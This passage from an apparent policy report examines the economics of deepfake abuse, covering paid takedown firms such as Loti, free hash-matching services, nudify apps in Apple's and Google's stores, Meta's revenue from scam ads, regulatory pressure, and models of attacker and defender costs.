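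Fraudsters can choose a generator that adds no label, so both laws mostly reveal synthetic pictures made by people who weren't trying to hide anything. Proof that a picture is real has to come from the camera. From January 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer a hidden record of a picture's origin. Once a phone has the signing software, signing each extra picture costs its owner almost nothing. This could raise the share of real pictures with a record much faster than free certificates can, if platforms leave the records in place.

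## Paid removal: the takedown and reputation firms

Someone has to find each copy of a fake, work out who controls the page and ask them to delete it, because detectors and signed records don't take it off the internet. Loti AI, a Seattle company founded around 2022, sells this service to actors, musicians, politicians and chief executives. Luke Arrigoni, its co-founder and chief executive, used to be a data scientist at the talent agency CAA, which is now a Loti partner, according to GeekWire.

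### Finding a face and getting it deleted

Clients give Loti genuine photos, videos and recordings. Loti's software uses these to search social networks, adult sites and the rest of the public web for the client's face or voice, and for accounts that impersonate the client. TheWrap's *Inside the AI Ground War Against Celebrity Deepfakes* reports that Loti scans about 100 million images and videos a day. In a 2024 press release, Loti put the number at 450 million "digital assets", which may include other kinds of file.

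Loti searches for a client's likeness rather than for traces of AI. AI detectors struggle as generators improve, but Arrigoni says better generators make Loti's search easier, because a more realistic fake looks more like the client. However, the search also turns up harmless material, such as fan videos. Arrigoni says about half of Loti's clients don't mind this material and leave it up.

Arrigoni says platforms usually delete explicit material promptly when Loti asks. Impostor accounts are more common and harder to remove. If a website ignores a request, Loti writes to the companies that register its address, deliver its pages and process its payments. Losing a supplier can close a site, as happened with MrDeepFakes. This approach fails with sites hosted in Russia, which can use domestic suppliers instead, and Arrigoni tells clients that "Russia is out of bounds". Loti can still get social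 media posts that link to a Russian site removed, which reduces the site's audience.

Removal also depends on having a legal ground that a platform accepts. Sternlicht (2024), in *Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that’s costing creators millions*, describes the case of Ashley Suarez, a model whose pictures somebody reposted on Instagram with a different face. Her family hired a firm called Takedowns.AI. Its chief executive says platforms at first rejected complaints like hers because they treated face-swaps as "transformative works", an exception in copyright law. Instagram also told the firm twice that its authority to act for Suarez was unclear. The firm then threatened the impostor with legal action, and the account disappeared a few days later.

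### What clients pay

Axios' *Sony Music backs AI rights startup Vermillio* (2025) gives the prices and funding of Vermillio, Loti's best-known rival. The figures for Ceartas, a smaller firm, come from *Ceartas DMCA*, an entry in Stanford's CodeX TechIndex directory.

| Firm | Main customers | Price | Investment raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loti, Seattle | Public figures, talent agencies, estates of dead celebrities | $2,500 a month | About $23 million |
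| Vermillio, Chicago | Film studios, record labels, performers | $4,000 a month, plus a fee on licences | $23.5 million |
| Ceartas, Dublin | Online creators and brands | Subscription | $5 million |

Loti declined to tell GeekWire its revenue. Vermillio's prices are hard to compare with other firms' because its *TraceID* listing in Amazon's software shop offers the same service for $2.65 a month per unit without defining a unit.

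Loti's fee covers unlimited takedown requests. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the actor Keanu Reeves pays the company thousands of dollars a month and that it sent nearly 40,000 requests for him in a year. At the standard price, that is about 75 cents a request. An assistant who spent five minutes on each request would need about 3,300 hours, the equivalent of nearly two full-time jobs. For someone targeted this heavily, the firm lowers the cost of removal.

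Suarez's family paid Takedowns.AI $2,000 to $3,000 a month and went into debt before she got a discount for signing up for two years. She still thinks it was worth it, because in her view Instagram listens to companies more than to creators.

Loti and Vermillio also want to earn money from copies that their clients permit. Vermillio takes a cut when a client licenses a likeness or a song to an AI service. In April 2026 Loti AI (2026) announced Interchange, a platform for the same purpose, and The Ankler's *Identity Is the New Piracy. Will You Get Paid For Your Likeness?* reports that Arrigoni sees royalties as the next phase of the business. Licensing may suit a performer who prefers payment to deletion, but it doesn't help a person who wants a fake nude removed.

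### How often removal works

Loti claims to remove 95% of offending material within 17 hours. The claim appeared in its 2024 press release and again in Loti AI's *Press Room*, in a summary of a March 2026 article. Since the figure was the same 18 months later, it is probably a slogan rather than a regularly updated measurement. It's also unclear whether the 95% includes sites that Loti doesn't expect to respond, such as the Russian ones.

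One prominent client's results look worse. Hilton (2026) writes in *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough* that, with Loti's help, she has identified more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of herself, and that more than 74,000 have been removed, or about 70%, leaving some 31,000. Paris Hilton is Loti's chief advocacy officer, so she has no reason to understate its success. Both figures could be accurate if the 95% covers only sites that normally respond, but a client cares about all the copies.

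Evidence from outside the industry is thin. In 2023, only 56% of copyright notices sent to TikTok led to a removal, according to company data reported in TorrentFreak's *TikTok Copyright Notices Up Again in 2023, Success Rate Collapses to 56%*. Those notices came from many kinds of senders, some surely with weak claims, so Loti's removal rate may be much higher.

Britain's free Revenge Porn Helpline, run by the charity SWGfL, reports almost the same success rate as Loti. In 2025 it reported more than 20,800 intimate images to websites and got over 94% removed (SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*). Like Loti's, this figure comes from the service itself, and the helpline's cases may be easier than a film star's. Still, no public evidence shows that paying gets a larger share of known images deleted.

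The last few per cent matter because they accumulate. Suppose 100 new copies of a fake appear every day and 95 of them disappear within 17 hours. At most 67 of those 95 are visible at any moment. If the other five stay up permanently, there are 1,825 of them after a year. According to the helpline's annual report, any image left online keeps causing distress because victims don't know whether people are still viewing or sharing it (Revenge Porn Helpline).

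### Free services and their gaps

SWGfL also runs StopNCII, which stops copies of a picture from spreading. An adult selects the picture on their phone or computer, which calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with what users upload and can block a match. In its first four years, people used the service to protect two million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. Meta plans to add fingerprints of intimate images it has removed from its apps, so other companies can block them too (SWGfL).

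Take It Down does the same for pictures of people under 18. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs the service, which is separate from the law of the same name. British children can use Report Remove without giving their names. Staff at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess each picture and share fingerprints of the illegal ones (IWF, *Analysis of Report Remove*). In the first half of 2026, Report Remove received 420 reports from children about suspected fakes, more than the 397 in the whole of 2025 (ESCB).

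| Free service | Who can use it | What it looks for | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | Adults | Copies of a picture the victim has | Companies that have joined |
| Take It Down | People pictured when under 18 | Copies of a picture the victim has | Companies that have joined |
| Report Remove | Under-18s in the UK | Copies of a picture the child has reported | Companies that receive IWF fingerprints |
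| YouTube's likeness detection | Creators who verify their identity | The person's face | YouTube |

The fingerprint services need the picture, and a girl who has only heard that classmates are sharing a fake nude may not have it. The services can't match pictures on forums that refuse to take part or in encrypted private chats. A fingerprint can survive a little cropping or compression, but running the same school photo through a nudifier again, at an average of 31 cents an image, produces a different picture with a different fingerprint.

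Likeness detection works better on new fakes because it searches for the face. YouTube first offered it in October 2025 to creators who share in its advertising income. They prove who they are with an identity document and a short video of themselves, review the matches and ask YouTube to remove the fakes. TikTok was testing a similar tool in July 2026, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Each company searches only its own site, so creators must enrol separately on each, and the forums that specialise in sexual deepfakes have no reason to build such a tool.

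### Who can afford a search

Unlike the free services, Loti searches many sites at once. Its standard price is $30,000 a year, far more than most families can afford. It also offers a free plan. Loti says its system scans the web continuously however many people it is searching for, so basic protection for one more person adds no strain (Loti AI). If that is right, celebrities' fees already pay for the expensive part, and Loti could protect everyone else very cheaply. But the free plan had a waiting list, and paying clients get more features. In November 2026 Loti (2026) launched a consumer app with Hilton's media company.

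Loti still requires users to be at least 18, because its scans include adult sites and showing a child the results would be illegal. It has said that a family plan is "coming soon". School pupils, who suffer much of the harm from nudifiers, therefore depend on the fingerprint services, schools and police.

Stalkers could misuse cheaper paid searches. FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* advertises plans from $5 a week and a $50 monthly plan that includes help with takedowns. Guests can start with free searches after proving that they are human. Loti checks that customers are searching for themselves, but a service without such a check could let a stalker upload someone else's photo.

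### Earning while the problem lasts

Loti charges the same subscription fee however many takedown requests it sends, so each extra copy of a deepfake costs it a little and earns it nothing. Like other subscription firms, it would lose its customers if deepfakes stopped, but its flat fee gives it no reason to work slowly. A firm that charged per removal would earn more as copies multiplied. Arrigoni told TheWrap "We're not trying to be war profiteers" and says he chose a flat fee so as not to penalise the people targeted most, particularly women.

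Loti also has little influence over how many fakes people make. The firm's lobbying is evidence against a conflict of interest. Hilton uses her article to urge Congress to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate approved in January 2026 and which would let victims sue the people who make and distribute sexually explicit deepfakes. If victims could recover the cost of removal that way, the person who caused the harm would pay for it, but victims would first have to find that person, which is often impossible.

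Defenders of the trade also argue that it pushes platforms to improve. Loti sends up to tens of thousands of requests a day, enough to measure how each platform responds, and it gave The Ankler response rates for platforms from TikTok to Pinterest. Takedowns.AI's chief executive says that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok became better at removing face-swaps after his firm kept reporting them. But the firm complained for months about an impostor who used the creator Carolina Samani's videos to attract 210,000 followers, and Instagram deleted the account only while Fortune was investigating. If Suarez is right that companies get more attention, individuals may wait longer, because a platform with a fixed number of reviewers can't serve firms first without delaying everyone else.

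### Charging to remove, and removing the truth

Unlike Loti, mugshot websites published the pictures they removed. They copied police photos of arrested people from American public records, made them easy to find by name on Google, and charged the people in them for removal, including people who had not been convicted. Paying one site didn't remove the photo from others. In 2018 California charged four alleged owners of Mugshots.com with extortion. Prosecutors said the site had collected more than $2 million from about 5,700 people in three years, or roughly $350 each.

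By then, some states had banned removal fees, Google had lowered the sites' rankings, and payment companies had stopped serving them, all of which hurt the trade. The same scheme would be easier with deepfakes, since the operator could make the pictures instead of waiting for an arrest. It would also be easier to prosecute, because the operator could not argue, as a mugshot site could, that it was publishing a true public record.

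Takedown notices are also open to abuse. Under American copyright law, a platform can be sued for ignoring a valid notice but usually faces no penalty for deleting a lawful page, so platforms tend to comply. Pixel Envy's *Automated Copyright Takedown Requests Are the Bane of the Civilized Web* discusses an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that automated services hired by OnlyFans creators had got unrelated pages removed from Google's results.

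Those were mistakes, but some firms have sent false notices on purpose. In 2023 Forbidden Stories, a consortium of journalists, used about 50,000 leaked documents to expose Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm that hid unwelcome articles about its clients. One method was to copy a true article onto another website, backdate the copy and claim that the original infringed its copyright. Researchers at Lumen, a Harvard archive of takedown notices, had described more than 30,000 notices that appeared to use this trick. A reporter can challenge such a notice, but the article may be missing from search results in the meantime.

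### Paid help after the 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, whether the request comes from the person pictured or somebody they have authorised. This weakens one reason to hire a firm. Instagram could no longer delay a properly authorised request about a nude by questioning the firm's authority, and the person pictured no longer needs a firm's influence. The change is larger for children, because the older law makes platforms report child sexual abuse material but doesn't oblige them to remove it, as Shehan (2026) noted in Senate testimony for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

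Paying a firm to search for copies of a fake is still worthwhile, perhaps more than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman can find 30% of the copies alone and a firm can find 80%. Before platforms had a duty to act on requests, they deleted 40% of what either reported, so hiring the firm raised the share of copies removed from 12% to 32%. If platforms now delete 95%, the firm raises it from 28.5% to 76%. The firm's advantage grows from 20 points to 47.5 because each copy it finds is more likely to be deleted. If platforms already deleted 80% of what firms reported, but only 40% of what she reported, the advantage was 52 points and falls slightly. A victim who already has the link to the only copy gains nothing by paying, since the platform must act on a free request.

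Most of Loti's requests probably fall outside the Act, which covers impostor accounts and fake endorsements only if they contain intimate images. The proposed NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their face and voice in general. GeekWire counts it among the "regulatory tailwinds" behind Loti, which seems right, since a broader right to removal would give the firm more content to find and more power to get it deleted.

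The 48-hour duty may also attract false requests. It provides no appeal for the person who posted an image, and it protects platforms that delete lawful material in good faith. Someone who wants to suppress an accurate report containing a nude or sexual image could sign a false statement that the image shows them without their consent, and a platform with two days to decide would have little reason to refuse.

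## Meta, Apple and Google: income from abusive sellers and the cost of removing them

Nudifiers and fraudsters buy many of the same services as honest businesses, often from the same companies. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells them advertising. Apple and Google take a share of what customers pay inside apps. Indicator looked at ten leading nudify sites in late 2025 and also found smaller suppliers, including the social network X, which sold one site a blue badge.

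| Service | Example | What the supplier earns |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Nudifier and scam ads on Facebook and Instagram | The price of each ad |
| App stores | Nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores | A commission on customers' payments, plus the price of ads inside the store |
| Website delivery | Five of the ten sites used Cloudflare | Fees, if the site is on a paid plan |
| Sign-in | Six of the ten let customers log in with Google | Nothing directly |
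| Badge | One site had a blue badge on X | A subscription |
| Payment | Some sites take PayPal or cards | A small share of each payment |

### Nudifier ads on Facebook and Instagram

Indicator found more than 25,000 nudifier ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, but the true number was probably much higher. In a lawsuit announced that June, Meta alleged that one Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline, had run over 87,000 ads for its CrushAI nudify apps. According to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 'Nudify' App Ads*, the company used at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages, along with harmless-looking pictures, to get past Meta's checks.

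The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* describes 43 Facebook pages that ran more than 7,600 ads for apps that could undress women or put their faces on naked or bikini-clad bodies. The pages listed GatherOne as the payer, which the researchers could see only because EU law requires platforms to disclose it. GatherOne is one of 11 agencies through which Meta sells nearly all its advertising in China. Indicator (2026) collected 11,336 nudifier ads that had run since February, and only about 40 seemed to come from GatherOne. The two samples barely overlap, so each must miss many ads.

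Nobody outside Meta knows how much it earned from these ads, but the sellers' income sets a rough upper limit. The highest estimate of nudify websites' income is about $37 million a year. If the sites had spent all of it on Meta's ads, that would have been 0.02% of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion. Nudify apps also advertise, and their income is less certain.

Indicator (2026) found that the nudifiers buying ads were mostly smaller sites and apps, while the largest relied on referrals and returning customers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated that display ads brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites. Removing every ad would therefore make it harder for new nudifiers to find customers but would have little effect on the established ones. Some ads seemed to lead to services that never delivered the promised pictures, so scammers may be defrauding would-be abusers.

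### What the app stores earn

In the Tech Transparency Project's April 2026 search tests, 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could digitally undress women. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an ad Apple had sold for such an app. Google showed a scrolling row of ads that included some of the most explicit apps in the test. Apple's suggested search terms led to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led to two.

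The apps had earned $122 million over their lifetimes. The stores' usual commission is 15% to 30%, according to Gadget Review's *How Apple and Google Are Profiting From Non-Consensual AI Abuse Apps*. If customers paid the $122 million, all of it through the stores, Apple and Google together received between $18 million and $37 million. If the $122 million is what developers kept after commission, the stores received between $22 million and $52 million. Both ranges include money from people who used the apps for purposes other than abuse.

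Apple had revenue of about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, had about $350 billion in 2024. Together they took in about $85 million an hour, so even $52 million is less than 40 minutes of their combined revenue.

A much larger figure appeared in October. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy could reach 135 apps capable of undressing people, and that customers had spent a total of $3.9 billion in these apps to date. The stores' commission on that would be $585 million to $1.17 billion. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrongly presents the full $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's own revenue from nudify apps. Many of the apps must also have large numbers of ordinary users, because the researchers searched for terms as broad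 as "AI photo editor".

The $3.9 billion is therefore a poor measure of what the stores earn from abuse, but it helps explain what they are reluctant to remove. A store loses almost nothing by banning an app that sells only fake nudes, but if it bans a popular photo editor that can also make them, it loses the commission on everyone else who uses the editor. Such apps are common. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* describes a study in which Cornell and Georgetown researchers found 420 face-swap apps in the stores and tested 155. About 70% of those tested would put a face on a nude body without any technical safeguard, and none was advertised as a nudifier.

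### Scam ads in Meta's internal documents

Scam ads are worth far more to Meta than nudifier ads. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published figures from Meta's internal documents, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that the scam ads with the clearest signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year and that users saw 15 billion of them a day. These figures cover all scams, whether or not they used AI.

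According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", according to another document. The team could therefore have removed at most about 4% of that income, and less if it blocked honest advertisers by mistake.

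Meta made advertisers bid more to win its ad auctions if it suspected them of fraud but was less than 95% certain. The policy aimed to make fraud less profitable, but Meta collects the extra money. In a hypothetical case where suspected scammers pay 50% more per ad and buy 30% fewer ads, users see less fraud and Meta's income from these advertisers rises by 5%. If they buy 40% fewer ads, that income falls by 10%. Meta says its tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

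Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Scam ads may not have fallen as much as reports did, because people who expect no response may stop reporting. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

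### Is the income worth protecting?

Firms may enforce their rules weakly because the income from abusive sellers is worth protecting, or because policing costs more than they lose by doing nothing. The first explanation fits scam ads well. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to one document, income from the riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement".

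The best evidence comes from China, where Meta's advertising sales reached $18.4 billion in 2024. Reuters reported that Meta attributed about 19% of this to scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024, a drop equivalent to about $1.8 billion in sales over a full year. After Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave his views, the company asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

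Meta knew how to remove these ads because it had just done so. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. But another document from May 2025 seems inconsistent with his account. Staff had found 800 accounts that brought in $28 million a month from rule-breaking ads. They decided against punishing the agencies behind most of the spending because "the revenue impact is too high", and proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million.

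The 95% threshold makes sense for a company that doesn't pay for the fraud. Suppose an advertiser spends $10,000 and, if it is a scammer, takes $30,000 from victims. If Meta had to repay the victims, it would lose money on average by keeping advertisers with more than a one in three chance of being scammers. Since Meta repays nothing, it can profit from an advertiser that is 90% likely to be a scammer. Britain's refund rule doesn't change this because banks pay the refunds, even though a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023.

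The second explanation fits nudifiers better, though policing them is cheap. Testing the 95 apps in the April searches for an hour each, with staff costing $100 an hour, would cost $9,500. Finding hidden features across both stores would cost far more, but still little for companies of this size. However, the person in the picture bears the harm, so before the publicity a store lost almost nothing by leaving the apps alone, and even a cheap check would have brought it almost no financial return.

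Cost is a poor excuse for Meta's failure to stop repeat offenders, since blocking a known web address takes little more than a list. Of the 11,336 ads that Indicator collected, at least 5,909 promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

Meta may instead be protecting the agencies. Its 11 Chinese agencies brought in an average of about $1.7 billion each in 2024, so dropping one over nudifier ads could cost Meta far more than the ads were worth. At least two dozen pages belonging to the agency GatherOne kept advertising after Meta had removed some of their ads, and GatherOne collected four awards at a Meta event in January 2026. The Tech Transparency Project suspects that Meta tolerates GatherOne because of the business it brings in, but carelessness could also explain these facts.

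### Payments for mass-produced AI videos

Platforms also pay people to post synthetic media. YouTube generally gives creators in its partner programme 55% of the income from ads on their longer videos, whether or not the videos are AI-generated. Facebook has paid bonuses for popular posts, and some people have earned them by posting AI-generated pictures in bulk.

Such payments favour whoever can produce most cheaply. If ads on a video bring in $100, the creator gets $55 and YouTube keeps $45. A creator who spent $60 making the video loses $5, while one who generated a similar video for $1 makes $54. If viewers would otherwise have watched another video, YouTube gains nothing from the cheap one, and it loses money if they get bored and leave. It therefore has a much weaker incentive to pay for such videos than Meta has to run scam ads.

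In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against "repetitious" content as a rule against "inauthentic" content. Channels that break it can lose their ad income. The rule covers mass-produced videos but doesn't ban AI. It costs less to enforce than removing scam ads, because YouTube only has to stop paying and can leave the videos up. Most of these videos don't depict a real person, so they mainly hurt other creators competing for the same viewers.

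### What changed after exposure

| Pressure | What the firms did | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's suit against CrushAI's maker, June 2025 | Meta announced new software to detect nudifier ads | Thousands more ads appeared that year |
| Tech Transparency Project's first store report, January 2026 | Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps | In April, 38 apps in its search results could undress women |
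| The April report | Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven | By June, nudifiers no longer came up in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's searches |
| San Francisco's letters about 13 apps, July 2026 | Google removed all five of its apps; Apple removed three of eight and warned four developers | In October, a teenager's account could reach 135 apps |
| The October report | Apple tightened its rules three days after a request for comment | In November, researchers described a network of over 400 disguised apps and websites |

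Apple and Google removed apps quickly whenever a journalist, watchdog or city named them. San Francisco also threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. If each of the 13 apps counted as one violation, the minimum would be only $325,000, but a court that counted every sale could impose far more. Apple and Google have ordinary customers and a reputation to protect, and the listed apps were worth little to them.

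In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudifiers by searching for common terms. By October, its searches no longer found them, and both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". This is a real improvement, because a curious teenager now has to spend more time guessing which ordinary-looking app can create nude images.

But sellers responded by hiding what their apps do. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the network of more than 400 apps and websites, whose apps looked harmless until someone installed them. Researchers traced it to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Removal also doesn't affect copies people already have. Apps on the test phones in October kept working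 after the stores had removed them.

Abusive apps are awkward for Apple because it has defended its commission of up to 30% partly by arguing that its review process keeps customers safe, as 9to5Mac noted. Its new rules address disguised apps by prohibiting hidden features. Whether they work depends on how often Apple rechecks apps after approving them.

Meta's results are worse. Indicator counted about 1,500 ads a month in 2026, compared with about 2,100 in 2025, but the difference could easily reflect how hard its reporters looked. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the 2026 ads, though many had already reached users. In September, Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reported that Meta had failed to detect 332 ads containing child sexual abuse material, some made from photos of real children, and had taken days to remove them. The publicity led GatherOne to suspend new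 applications from advertisers of nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services.

The CrushAI suit also shows the weakness of suing advertisers one at a time, because even if a court punishes Joy Timeline, another seller can open an account almost immediately. A Reuters reporter rented advertising accounts for $30 or less each through agencies linked to Meta's Chinese partners, told the agencies he wanted to run banned ads, and ran ads promising a 10% weekly return.

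### Fines large enough to matter

In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Meta's AI tools had aided investment scams, ruling that federal securities law barred the claims (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In another suit, over scam ads, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping every misleading post from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

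On 22 October 2026 Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over scams, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state wants Meta to pay penalties and give up its profits from the ads, which would directly address its incentive to run them. The complaint also alleges that Meta opposed rules that would make advertisers prove who they are.

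On 3 December the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, including ads with AI-made versions of public figures recommending investments. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover. Six percent of Meta's 2024 revenue is about $10 billion, more than its estimated yearly worldwide income from its most suspicious scam ads. Meta firmly rejects the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and any fine could be much smaller. But Meta's old forecast of $1 billion already looks low as a guide to what governments can demand, since a New Mexico judge ordered the company in October to pay $25 billion over false statements about data privacy (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After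 NM Data Privacy Trial*).

Meta's documents suggest that it responds to such threats country by country. In late 2024, its managers chose to concentrate on places where they feared regulators would act soon, rather than crack down everywhere. Stone denies that Meta acts only when forced. If the documents are right, a credible threat from EU regulators should reduce scam ads in Europe, but fraudsters could move their ad spending to countries with weaker regulators.

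The Commission also wants advertisers' identities checked, which would be harder to get round. Such checks are evidently practical, since consultants Meta hired to study the Chinese market found that Google already required thorough ones there. Meta's staff concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

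## Do the incentives favour attackers or defenders?

Fakes were cheap in nearly all eight cases, but some attackers did better than others. Their success depended more on who bore the loss and whether that person could do anything to prevent it.

| Case | Cost of an attempt | Who pays for defence | Who earns | Who bears the harm | What interrupted the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudifiers | About 31 cents a picture | Public lawyers and charities, mostly after the harm | Operators, affiliates and resellers | The person in the picture | Lawsuits and app-store removals, often briefly |
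| MrDeepFakes | $87.50 on average for a custom video | Prosecutors and regulators | The site and its video makers | The people depicted | A supplier stopped serving the site |
| Arup and cloned voices | Little for software, far more for labour | Companies, banks and families | Fraudsters and money launderers | Whoever sent the money, or a British bank | A call to head office, after 15 transfers |
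| Firms selling detection | A phone call to a bank | Banks, employers and governments | Detection firms and their investors | Mostly the same buyers | An alarm, if staff followed it up |
| Tests of detectors | Nothing extra to shrink a picture or change generator | Buyers, who also pay to review false alarms | Vendors of good and bad detectors | Buyers, and honest people wrongly flagged | Commercial detectors, for between a quarter and nearly all of the fakes |
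| C2PA certification | Almost nothing to photograph a fake on a screen | Device makers and publishers | Certificate authorities and advisers | Honest people whose pictures have no record | Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer exposed a fault |
| Paid removal | About 31 cents for a new version | The person in the picture, or a charity | Takedown firms | The person in the picture | Platforms deleted about 70% of the known fakes of Paris Hilton |
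| Meta, Apple and Google | The price of an ad, plus up to $30 to rent an account | The platforms, mostly under outside pressure | The sellers and the platforms | Scam victims and people in fake nudes | Publicity, then removal of the named apps |

Few of these attacks stopped because someone recognised a fake. MrDeepFakes closed when it lost a supplier, Arup's employee learned of the fraud from head office, and Apple removed apps that a watchdog had named. Detectors catch fakes, but staff still have to check each alarm.

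Attackers have the clearest advantage when they target a private person with a fake picture that does harm even if nobody believes it. Defenders can have the advantage when one organisation holds the money, bears the loss and sets its own payment rules.

### Cheap fakes and the other costs of an attack

The usual argument that AI favours attackers has three premises:

1. A fake costs less to make than to expose.
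2. Cheaper fakes lead attackers to make more attempts.
3. More attempts cause more harm.

Thorough authentication is expensive, but calling the finance director back to check a request is not. Gazis and colleagues stress the cost of authentication, but even they advise organisations to manage the whole process, from the creation of a fake to the response after an incident, rather than rely on software that flags deepfakes.

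It is also doubtful that cheaper fakes always lead to many more attempts, because the fake is only part of what an attack costs. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that most internet users come through each year unharmed, even though so many have poor security, because someone who attacks a whole population has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that customer's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

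In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) divides the attacker's job into choosing a target, attacking successfully and turning the result into money. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Spam is scalable, but the "Stuck in London" scam, in which a criminal poses as a stranded friend who needs money, is not, because somebody has to hold each conversation. A family-emergency call in a cloned voice is much the same scam by telephone.

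Suppose such a call costs $25, including 50 cents for the cloning software. Free software would cut the cost by only 2%. If AI also found the grandchild's voice online, looked up the grandmother's number and did the talking, the cost might fall to $1. A scammer who keeps $5,000 from each success would then break even with one success in 5,000 calls, instead of one in 200. So attackers probably gain more from AI that replaces their labour than from AI that makes a voice more convincing.

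Finding people who would fall for a scam is expensive too. Let d be the share of people who would fall for it and T the share of calls that must succeed for the scam to be profitable. Herley shows that the scammer needs an observable characteristic, such as age or address, that is at least T/d times as common among people who would fall for the scam as among people who wouldn't. If one person in 10,000 would fall for it and one call in 20 must succeed, the characteristic has to be 500 times as common. For comparison, he cites figures showing that mammograms, after decades of medical research, flag women with breast cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it.

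Cheaper calls relax this constraint. If the cost per call falls from $25 to $1, the scammer needs one success in 500 calls instead of one in 20, so the sign has to be only 20 times as common. That is still demanding, but the scammer can profitably target many more victims.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats unpromising targets as the scammer's false positives, because they take up time and yield nothing. An absurd email filters out sceptical people early, so the scammer spends time only on those most likely to pay. A chatbot that costs almost nothing per conversation makes this filter less necessary, so a scammer could send a plausible story and talk to everyone who replies.

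Turning access into money is harder to automate. When Herley wrote, criminals sold stolen bank passwords for a tiny fraction of the sums in the accounts, because banks could reverse most transfers and each money mule could be used for only one or two. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned just $2.7 million. Criminals can use AI to help write to mules, but not to recruit them. Cryptocurrency has probably done more than voice cloning to loosen this constraint, because nobody can reverse the payment.

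Herley's argument applies only to attackers who want money. A boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has already chosen his target, and he doesn't need to persuade her to do anything or make money from the image. Cheaper generation removes nearly all the expense and effort for him, and more attempts do mean more harm.

The nudifier's operator needs advertising, search engines and payment firms to find customers and take their money. Pressure on these services can work, but some of the trade will move. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro draw a parallel with FOSTA and SESTA, two American bills against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertising stopped operating two weeks after Congress passed the bills in 2018. Within months, both the number of such adverts and visits to offshore sites had risen.

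### When both sides spend more

An advantage for attackers today may not last as spending grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their investment. One of their models concerns software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average the attacker is left with

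A × (N − D) / N

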